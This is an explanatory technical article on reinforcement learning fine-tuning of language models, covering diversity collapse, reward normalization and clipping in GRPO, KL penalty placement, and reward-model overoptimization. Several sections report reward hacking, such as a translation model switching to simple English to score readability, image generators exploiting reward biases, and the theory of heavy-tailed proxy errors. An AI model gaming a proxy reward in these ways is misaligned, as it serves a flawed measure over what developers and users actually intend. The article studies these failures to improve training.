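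These small bonuses work only at the right scale. If the software multiplied the adjusted rewards by four, the correction would overshoot, and the rarest of the three answers would become about 11 times as likely as the anchor. Any rescaling therefore has to come before MARA.

On the "1 or 2" task, many MARA runs learned the required format while still giving both numbers nearly equally often. In a harder test with creative and open-ended requests, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts, then drew ten responses to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO, a common algorithm that evaluates each response relative to others for the same prompt, and with RLOO, a closely related algorithm on which they built MARA.

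| | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.166 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.317 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.280 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.451 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.604 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA did best on held-out reward and distinct answers, but the evidence is modest. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for distinct answers. If the errors are independent, the better MARA run leads GRPO by slightly less than two standard errors of the difference on each measure. GRPO produced only slightly fewer distinct answers than the original model, so there was little collapse to repair. Whether training preserved diversity also depends on the measure. Under every method, including MARA, semantic diversity (the average distance in meaning between responses) fell below the original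 model's level, while a measure based on distinct word sequences rose.

In drug design, MARA's gains were also small. On one task, with 10,000 reward evaluations, it found an average of 6,834 different high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. Its molecules scored slightly lower on a measure of structural variety, at 59 compared with 67.

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. Suppose two different answers are both correct and each has a reward of 1. If 12 of 16 attempts give the first answer and 4 give the second, the scaled reward is 1.33 for each attempt with the first answer and 4 for each with the second. The method sets a minimum share so that very rare outcomes don't receive extreme rewards. In the idealized setting, the policy converges to outcome probabilities proportional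 to the original rewards, provided none is negative.

Without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by four leaves this target unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. The reverse is true of the tilted policy. The method therefore suits a verifier, whose zero has a meaning, better than a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero is arbitrary.

The experiments used HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid solutions. They measured the share of those solutions that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained with a KL penalty, found over repeated samples. Inverse probability scaling found 44% on causal graphs, compared with 16% for GRPO, 90% on three-dimensional structures, compared with 32%, and 61% on logical expressions, compared with 10%. These effects are much larger than MARA's on the creative task, but they depended heavily on the settings. With groups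 of only four attempts, the model found 18% of solutions on causal graphs, hardly better than with GRPO. The method also needs outcomes that repeat often enough to be counted, and long free-form responses rarely repeat.

Both methods keep more of the responses that the proxy reward scores highly, whether or not those scores are right. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA can be read as selectively reducing the KL penalty for high-scoring responses. If a flawed reward model scores a bizarre response above the threshold, MARA gives it a bonus that is larger the less likely the response was under the reference policy. The gains on a second reward model suggest that this did little harm in the creative task. Sinha and colleagues also warn that increasing diversity can preserve undesirable modes if the reward fails to penalize them.

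### What the measurements show

Researchers documented the loss of diversity before they had these explanations. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues published *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which GX-Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also cites Kirk's paper, for showing that the KL penalty heavily influences the balance between diversity and alignment. In its own experiments, raising the sampling temperature during training increased diversity moderately, but less than strengthening the KL penalty did.

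*SuperHF* (2023), which tested a supervised alternative to RLHF, varied the KL coefficient β from 0 to 0.5. At 0, the model earned the highest rewards but gave very similar completions. At 0.35, its completions were about as varied as the original model's, and its rewards were slightly lower. This fits the theory for graded rewards, in which a larger β widens the target distribution.

More recent work on reasoning models tracks entropy collapse during training, in which a model's token choices become nearly deterministic, leaving it few new attempts to learn from. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems without a KL penalty. Four of the rewards measured only the model's own confidence, and each cut the average uncertainty per generated token from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 over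 100 steps. GRPO with rewards from real test cases left it at 0.92.

So the absence of a KL penalty doesn't by itself cause a rapid collapse. The confidence rewards directly rewarded sharper outputs, and the model's outputs became sharper partly because its answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer. Accuracy rose early under some of these rewards, then stalled or fell. Under one of them, self-certainty, it ended at 9.3% after 200 steps, while GRPO had reached 15.4% by step 100.

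Pass@k measures how lost variety affects problem-solving. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem that the model solves with probability p. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to about 61%. Pass@256 falls because the model now has only about a 23% chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts.

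Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observed this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with a verifier. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The share of training weight on problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64% by the end, so most of this later training raised the probability of answers the model already gave.

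Chen and colleagues argue that even one success in eight attempts means a problem is already solved for pass@256. If the true success rate p is 1/8, the chance of failing all 256 attempts is negligible. But a single success is weak evidence about p. A problem with p = 0.005 produces at least one success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. The argument holds for most such problems, but not for the hardest, which matter most here.

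Their intervention provides stronger evidence. Training only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's. These updates could only make the sampled wrong attempts less likely, because there were no correct attempts to reinforce. The higher the success rate on the training problems, the more pass@256 fell. Ordinary training enabled the model to solve some new problems, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. A fall in pass@k therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning taught the model nothing new.

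Diversity also falls on problems where the reward never favored any answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that trained models gave fewer distinct final answers than the original model, even on questions they had not yet solved. It attributes this to the models concentrating on fewer answers to solved questions, which then carries over to unsolved ones. The per-prompt formula can't capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

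### When lost diversity is a safety problem

Much of the harm from lost diversity is to the quality of a model's outputs. A story generator that reuses one plot is dull, and a drug-design model that proposes near-copies wastes laboratory time. Falling pass@k makes a model less useful for hard problems, but developers can often limit this by stopping training earlier. Training is also meant to reduce some kinds of variety. If a question has one right answer, a model should give it every time, and a safety reward should make dangerous responses rare.

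Lost diversity becomes a safety problem when people rely on variety to find failures. In automated red-teaming, one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful responses from another, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. A red-teaming model that has lost diversity can keep succeeding while testing the same weakness. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found that no value of the KL coefficient gave test prompts that were both effective and diverse. Adding explicit rewards for novelty worked better than tuning that coefficient, and helped more than raising the sampling temperature.

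Repeated sampling is also a common check on a single model, because a user has reason to doubt answers that disagree. After collapse, the answers agree whether or not they are right, so agreement is no longer good evidence of accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' confidence-trained models, outputs became more certain as problem-solving got worse.

Collapse can also be a symptom of reward hacking. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wu and colleagues describe image generators that earn high scores by converging on a single style or on overexposed pictures. They attribute this to over-optimizing for the reward model's biases. In such cases, the narrow outputs reveal what the reward model wrongly favors, so restoring variety without correcting the reward could hide the flaw.

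## What do normalization and clipping do during training?

Training software usually shifts, rescales or caps the raw reward before turning it into an advantage, and often rescales the advantage too. These steps can completely cancel a change in reward scale. Some of them also use a different scale for each prompt, which can make a meaningless difference in score count as much as a large one.

### What happens to a reward

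Before computing advantages, many programs transform each reward r as follows:

r′ = clip((r − m) / s, −c, c)

Here m is an average reward, s is a standard deviation, and clip replaces values above c with c and values below −c with −c. Some programs skip one or more of these steps.

Subtracting m, or centering, is a constant shift, so it doesn't alter the average update, but a good baseline makes individual updates less noisy.

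Dividing by s changes the reward scale. Many programs keep running estimates of m and s, which they update as new rewards arrive. *DCPO* (2025), a training method for language models, accumulates them over repeated visits to the same prompt. After i visits, the running mean is

μ_total = (μ_new + (i − 1) μ_old) / i

If half the attempts pass on the first visit and all pass on the second, the running mean is 0.75, so a pass still counts as better than average. Comparing attempts only within the second group would give each one an advantage of zero.

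The disadvantage of running estimates is that the scale drifts as the policy changes. If s halves because the model's responses have become more alike, the same gap in raw reward counts twice as much. A fixed penalty outside the normalized reward then becomes half as strong relative to the reward, even though β has not changed.

Clipping gives every response that scores above the cap the same reward, which removes the differences between them instead of rescaling them as normalization does. The order of the two steps matters. Take four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 100. Centering them and dividing by their standard deviation gives −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, so the outlier leaves the other three with almost the same value. Capping the rewards at 5 first gives −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52. Applying a cap of 5 after normalization would do nothing, because no value in a group of four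 can be more than √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations from the mean.

### Atari and PopArt

Reward clipping became common through Atari games, whose scoring scales vary widely. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that one step size would work across games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that clipping prevents the agent from telling large rewards from small ones.

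*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt, which normalizes the value network's training targets instead. PopArt tracks the targets' mean and standard deviation, and whenever they change, it adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions in the original units the same. Across games, typical gradient sizes ranged over more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping, almost four with it and less than two with PopArt. In the game Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership worth many points. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on 57 games. Its median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% without clipping, so adaptive normalization made clipping largely unnecessary.

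### Two other kinds of clipping

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, clips a ratio of probabilities. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

If the clipping parameter ε is 0.2 and the advantage A is positive, the objective stops rising once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was at the start of the batch. This limit is the same whether the advantage is 1 or 100. Because the limit resets with each batch, it slows training but doesn't change the policy that training eventually reaches.

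*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ratio clipping with exact calculations on a small set of answers. Clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, yet every run converged to the same policy as without clipping. In a more realistic version with random samples, reusing each batch eight times changed the final probabilities by a total of at most 0.074 across all the answers.

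Gradient clipping comes last and shrinks any KL term in the loss along with the reward term, so their balance within an update stays the same. Of the three kinds of clipping, only reward clipping changes which responses the objective favors.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, draws a group of G responses to each prompt and computes

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

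where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. The group mean replaces the value network that PPO needs. Dividing by σ gives every group the same scale, whatever the size of the differences in it:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 | 0.007 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| 0, 10, −10, 0 | 7.07 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |

The gaps in the second row are a thousand times as large as those in the first, but the advantages are the same. If the reward model's scores vary by a hundredth of a point for no good reason, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as on a real difference. Programs usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 only reduces the 1.41 in the first row to 1.39.

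Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the problem. If the two groups in the table formed one batch, the standard deviation of their centered rewards would be 5. The largest advantages would then be 0.002 in the first group and 2 in the second, which preserves the thousandfold difference.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, compares group and batch normalization by the total weight each gives a group. With group normalization, the squared advantages in every group add up to the same total, unless the rewards are all equal. With batch normalization, a group's total is proportional to the variance of its rewards. If one response in a group of eight scores slightly higher than seven tied ones, group normalization gives it an advantage of 2.47, the same as the only correct answer among eight would get.

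*SeeUPO* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that dividing advantages by a different number for each prompt can change which policy is best, while dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number doesn't. In experiments with Qwen3-4B and other models, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation was more robust than subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

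### Why the placement of the KL penalty matters

If every reward is four times as large, μ and σ are too, and the advantages don't change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves the same for ordinary policy gradient methods that normalize their returns. So if both teams in the opening example used GRPO, they could end up with identical models even though one team multiplied its scores by four.

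Whether normalization cancels a change in reward scale depends on where the software applies the KL penalty. As Lambert explains in a textbook on RLHF, the traditional method subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. If the software subtracts the penalty before normalizing, normalization rescales the reward and penalty together, so quadrupling the original rewards still makes the penalty a quarter as strong relative to the reward. If the penalty is in the loss, normalization rescales only the reward, and quadrupling the rewards has no effect.

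With the penalty in the loss, however, the strength of the penalty relative to the raw reward varies from prompt to prompt. Treating σ as fixed for one update, the gradient for a prompt is

(1/σ) × gradient of average reward − β × gradient of KL

Factoring out 1/σ shows that the update is equivalent to training on the raw rewards with a KL coefficient of βσ. With β = 0.04, this coefficient is about 0.0003 for the first group in the table and 0.28 for the second. Relative to the raw rewards, the KL penalty is therefore weakest in groups whose rewards differ least, where the differences are also most likely to be noise.

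The penalty's placement also affects whether it works as intended. There are too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so software estimates it from samples. The simplest estimate, K1, is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. GRPO usually uses a less noisy estimate called K3. Both give the right divergence on average, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this doesn't guarantee the right gradient. When an estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation leaves out how a change in the policy changes which responses it samples. For K1, the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference.

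In the experiments, K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse. K3 in the loss trained stably, although its gradient is wrong for the intended penalty. K1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient when the model trains on its own fresh samples, gave the best results. With β = 0.05, its average relative gain over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These runs didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the differences come from the penalty itself. The same β can therefore have quite different effects depending on which estimate is used and whether it is in the reward or the loss.

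### When the division helps and when it hurts

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticized dividing by the standard deviation when rewards come from a verifier. If a share p of attempts pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. Dividing by it therefore gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, keeps the centering but drops the division. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dr. GRPO's advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

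With pass-or-fail rewards, the distortion is limited. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that in a group of up to 16 attempts with mixed results, the standard deviation (σ) is at least 0.24. It can't be more than 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies rewards by between 2 and about 4. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a question's update is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division. All else being equal, a question that the model solves once in 16 attempts gets 48% as large an update under GRPO as one it solves half the time, and 23% as large under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than Dr. GRPO does, but still less than questions of medium difficulty.

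Measured effects are correspondingly small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, while Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* also found almost no difference in simulated control tasks, except in a short version of a pendulum task. There, the division hurt performance by giving as much weight to starting positions where returns barely varied as to those with the most to learn.

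The division does more harm when the rewards come from a noisy reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as a true value plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it accounts for about 1% of the reward variance on a prompt where the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but 80% on a prompt where they have a standard deviation of 0.05. Group normalization gives both prompts the same total squared advantage. Without the division, the noisier prompt's total would be about 1% of the other's.

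The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained on human comparisons. One version was trained with standard GRPO and the other with Darling, the paper's method for preserving diversity. Darling multiplies each response's quality score by how much the response differs in meaning from the rest of its group.

| | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Win rate on creative writing | Distinct answers |
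|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO with division | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Darling with division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Darling without division | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved both quality and diversity in the GRPO runs, but recovered very little of the diversity lost in training. It affected diversity much more in the Darling runs. It had little effect in mathematics, where a verifier gave clean scores of 0 or 1.

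The results fit the noise explanation but don't quite prove it. Each setting was tested with one trained model, and another language model judged quality. Removing the division also changes the overall size of the advantages relative to the KL term, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of changing how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar improvement. It notes that GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 much the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Replacing this division with a fixed multiplier of 6 led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward on open-ended tasks. The result has a similar limitation, because the multiplier sets a new scale as well as removing the old one, and a higher training reward doesn't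 necessarily mean a better response.

### Combining several rewards

Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for readability. The reward that varies most then has the most influence, even if it isn't the most important. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. GRPO divides the sum by its standard deviation, which rescales both rewards equally, so it cancels a change in the scale of the total reward but not a change in the scale of one part.

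Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more and penalized difficult Japanese words. A Llama model trained with GRPO eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English sentences instead, one of which scored 0.99 for readability.

MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

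A = (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (r₂ − μ₂) / σ₂ + …

With K uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards. Another language model compared the resulting translations with those of the original models. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won.

| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
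| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

MO-GRPO won in all five cases, and the Llama models trained by the other two methods were worse than the original. However, the Qwen model that won 88.8% of comparisons in Japanese scored almost the same as the original model on both accuracy and readability. Its advantage must lie mostly in something neither reward measured, so better-balanced rewards can't fully explain it.

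Normalizing each reward separately also brings back the noise problem for each one. If all the responses in a group are about equally readable, tiny differences in readability count as much as large differences in accuracy. A similar problem occurs in standard GRPO when one reward stops varying. *EFRame* (2025) warns that if the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, a secondary reward such as length determines the advantage. GRPO may then reward a wrong answer for being short.

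Small differences in reward can also be worth learning from. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. After standard GRPO, the model used the correct format 76% of the time, averaged over five runs. Without the division, it never used the correct format. A likely reason is that large differences in correctness dominated the updates, whereas standard GRPO magnified the format reward in groups where correctness was equal. Magnifying this reward was useful because the format check was reliable. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, then normalizes the summed advantages over the batch. With this method, the model used the correct format 81% of the time.

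Equal influence may not be what developers want, and changing the weights doesn't always produce the priorities they intend. In a mathematics task with rewards for correctness and for staying under a length limit, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long, because the length reward was much easier to earn. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

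Another option is to fix each reward's scale before training. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for medical question answering. They calculate each reward's mean and standard deviation over many responses from the initial model, normalize with those numbers for the whole run, and clip the results at 5 standard deviations. A one-point difference in accuracy therefore counts the same throughout training, before any later weighting. If the model improves a lot, however, clipping can erase differences between its best responses. For a reward that starts with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, all scores above 4.5 are treated as equal.

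Xu and colleagues didn't test the effect of freezing the statistics on its own. They used frozen statistics with two weighting methods, one that made all the rewards contribute equally and one that adapted the weights to the model's weaknesses and to risk. Training oscillated badly with equal contributions, so freezing alone didn't make it stable. On 100 hard medical questions, doctors found 21 severe errors with equal contributions and 9 with adaptive weights. This improvement came from the weights, since both methods used frozen scales. The weighted sum of the rewards then goes to GRPO. If GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation, freezing preserves the balance between rewards but not the scale of their total.

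### Small groups and rewards for diversity

With only two responses per prompt, dividing by σ discards everything except which response scored higher. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.001 or by 10. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation and get 0.71 and −0.71.) On average, a response's advantage then depends on how often it beats another response from the same model, not on how much it wins by. This prevents a single very large score from dominating an update, but it also gives near-ties as much weight as large wins.

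Centering also weakens the incentive for responses to differ when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, as in Darling. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus for being different, so subtracting the mean removes it. Two different good answers then get the same advantages as two copies of one good answer. Gao and colleagues calculate that a bonus based on differences between pairs keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four, three-sevenths in groups of eight, and less than half in groups of any size.

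They tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO without the division collapsed onto the most popular answers, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. With the division, the error rose to 0.51. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, and reduced the error to 0.08.

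In larger groups, the division can also change the policy that training settles on. Gao and colleagues studied a task with four possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for diversity. The table gives the probability of the best answer at the point where the average update is zero.

| Responses per group | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
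| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 |

The 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division gave the best answer with probability 0.695 in groups of four and 0.717 in groups of eight, close to the predictions. The division made the policy more varied at these two sizes and had almost no effect at three or six. Its effect changes with group size but follows no simple trend, so a developer who changes the group size to save computing time may also change how varied the trained model's answers are, even with the same rewards and the same weight on diversity.

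## When does stronger optimization turn into reward hacking?

Normalization and clipping affect how strongly training optimizes a proxy reward. Stronger optimization usually helps at first, because the proxy reward and the true reward mostly agree. Reward hacking begins when further gains in the proxy come mainly from its errors. When this happens depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy and how large the errors are among the highest-scoring responses.

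### The rise and fall of true reward

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model, which they treated as the true reward.

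They measured distance from the reference policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting score set to zero, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

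Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every proxy gain is a gain in true reward, so the true reward keeps rising.

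Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the true reward held up better. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, so the same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

Later work found similar curves for direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

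Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data helped, but they did not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their idealized model, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. With ten times as much data, the useful KL budget would therefore grow by only about 2.3 nats.

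Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model tested the effect of training on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fit almost as well. The experiments measured the height of the peak but not the KL divergence where it occurred, so the advice about the KL budget relies on the theory. The theory predicts that the gold score levels off rather than falls, because its proxy is the best possible estimate from the data and has no systematic errors to exploit.

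### What reward scale can and cannot change

In a run with a KL penalty, the effective temperature T determines how far along the curve the policy goes. T is the KL coefficient divided by the standard deviation of the proxy rewards under the reference policy. If those rewards are normally distributed and training reaches its optimum, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1/(2T²). Multiplying the rewards by four divides T by four, so d, the square root of the KL divergence, becomes four times as large.

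With this change, a run that would have stopped halfway to the peak stops at twice the peak distance. On Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, its gain in true reward drops from 85% of the maximum to 61%. Its gain in proxy reward, in the original units, is four times as large, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the change had helped.

In their experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL distance from the initial policy, but it did not raise the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other hyperparameters. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, so reward scale did not affect the optimum, but those runs still over-optimized the proxy.

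Multiplying rewards by a positive number can't create or remove errors in how the proxy ranks responses. If the proxy gives the worse of two equally common responses a higher score, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often, whatever the multiplier. A smaller multiplier limits both the damage from the proxy's errors and the benefit from its correct rankings.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

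A policy can sometimes exploit errors in a proxy reward while staying very close to the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this is possible. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error.

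The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A tail is heavy if the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential, whereas a normal distribution has light tails because its probability falls faster than any exponential.

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. True utility therefore rises as much as it would if the proxy had no error, and weakening the KL penalty always raises it further.

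Heavy tails change this completely. Suppose errors of at least 1,000,000 have a total probability of 10^−12 under the reference policy. A new policy raises that probability to 0.001 and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. This adds about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the expected proxy reward. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

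The new policy behaves like the reference policy in 999 of every 1,000 responses, so the proxy gain brings essentially no increase in true utility. With β = 0.05, the penalty for this change is 0.001. β would have to be about 50,000 to cancel the proxy gain.

If the tail of the reward error continues indefinitely, even a very small KL limit may not prevent reward hacking. For example, if the probability of an error above t is 1/t², errors above a billion have a probability of 10^−18. A policy that raises this probability to one in a million adds about 1,000 to the expected reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any chosen reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy within that limit has a higher expected proxy reward than the one chosen.

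Neither a larger β nor smaller rewards can fix this. Reward scale determines whether a best policy exists only in the borderline case of an exponential tail. If the probability of a reward above x falls as e^(−x/s), the training objective has a finite maximum only when β is greater than s. Multiplying the rewards by four also multiplies s by four, which can raise s above β and leave the problem without a best policy.

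Capping the reward limits how much the policy can gain from an error. If the software caps rewards at 10 and ordinary responses score about 0, the same change in policy adds only 0.01 to the expected reward instead of 1,000. But a cap isn't enough if the effective temperature is too low. If every other response scores exactly 0, the optimal odds of an error are 10^−12 × e^(10/β), which is about 2 in 100 million at β = 1 but better than even when β is below 0.36.

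Kwa and colleagues add that capping rewards can misrepresent the goal. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer an enormous profit to a large one.

### How likely are heavy-tailed errors?

The theorem about heavy-tailed rewards assumes that the average reward under the reference policy is finite and that the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require error and utility to be independent. The conclusion that true utility gains almost nothing also requires true utility to have light tails. A model with a limited text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards can't have a truly heavy tail, but their distribution can look heavy-tailed over a very wide range.

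The theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. A run that samples a billion responses has about a one in a thousand chance of drawing an error with a probability of 10^−12. If it did, a score of a million would be easy to spot in the logs. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which could allow real gains in utility. They are more concerned about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy held to that target may gain more reward by making rare errors more extreme than by improving ordinary responses.

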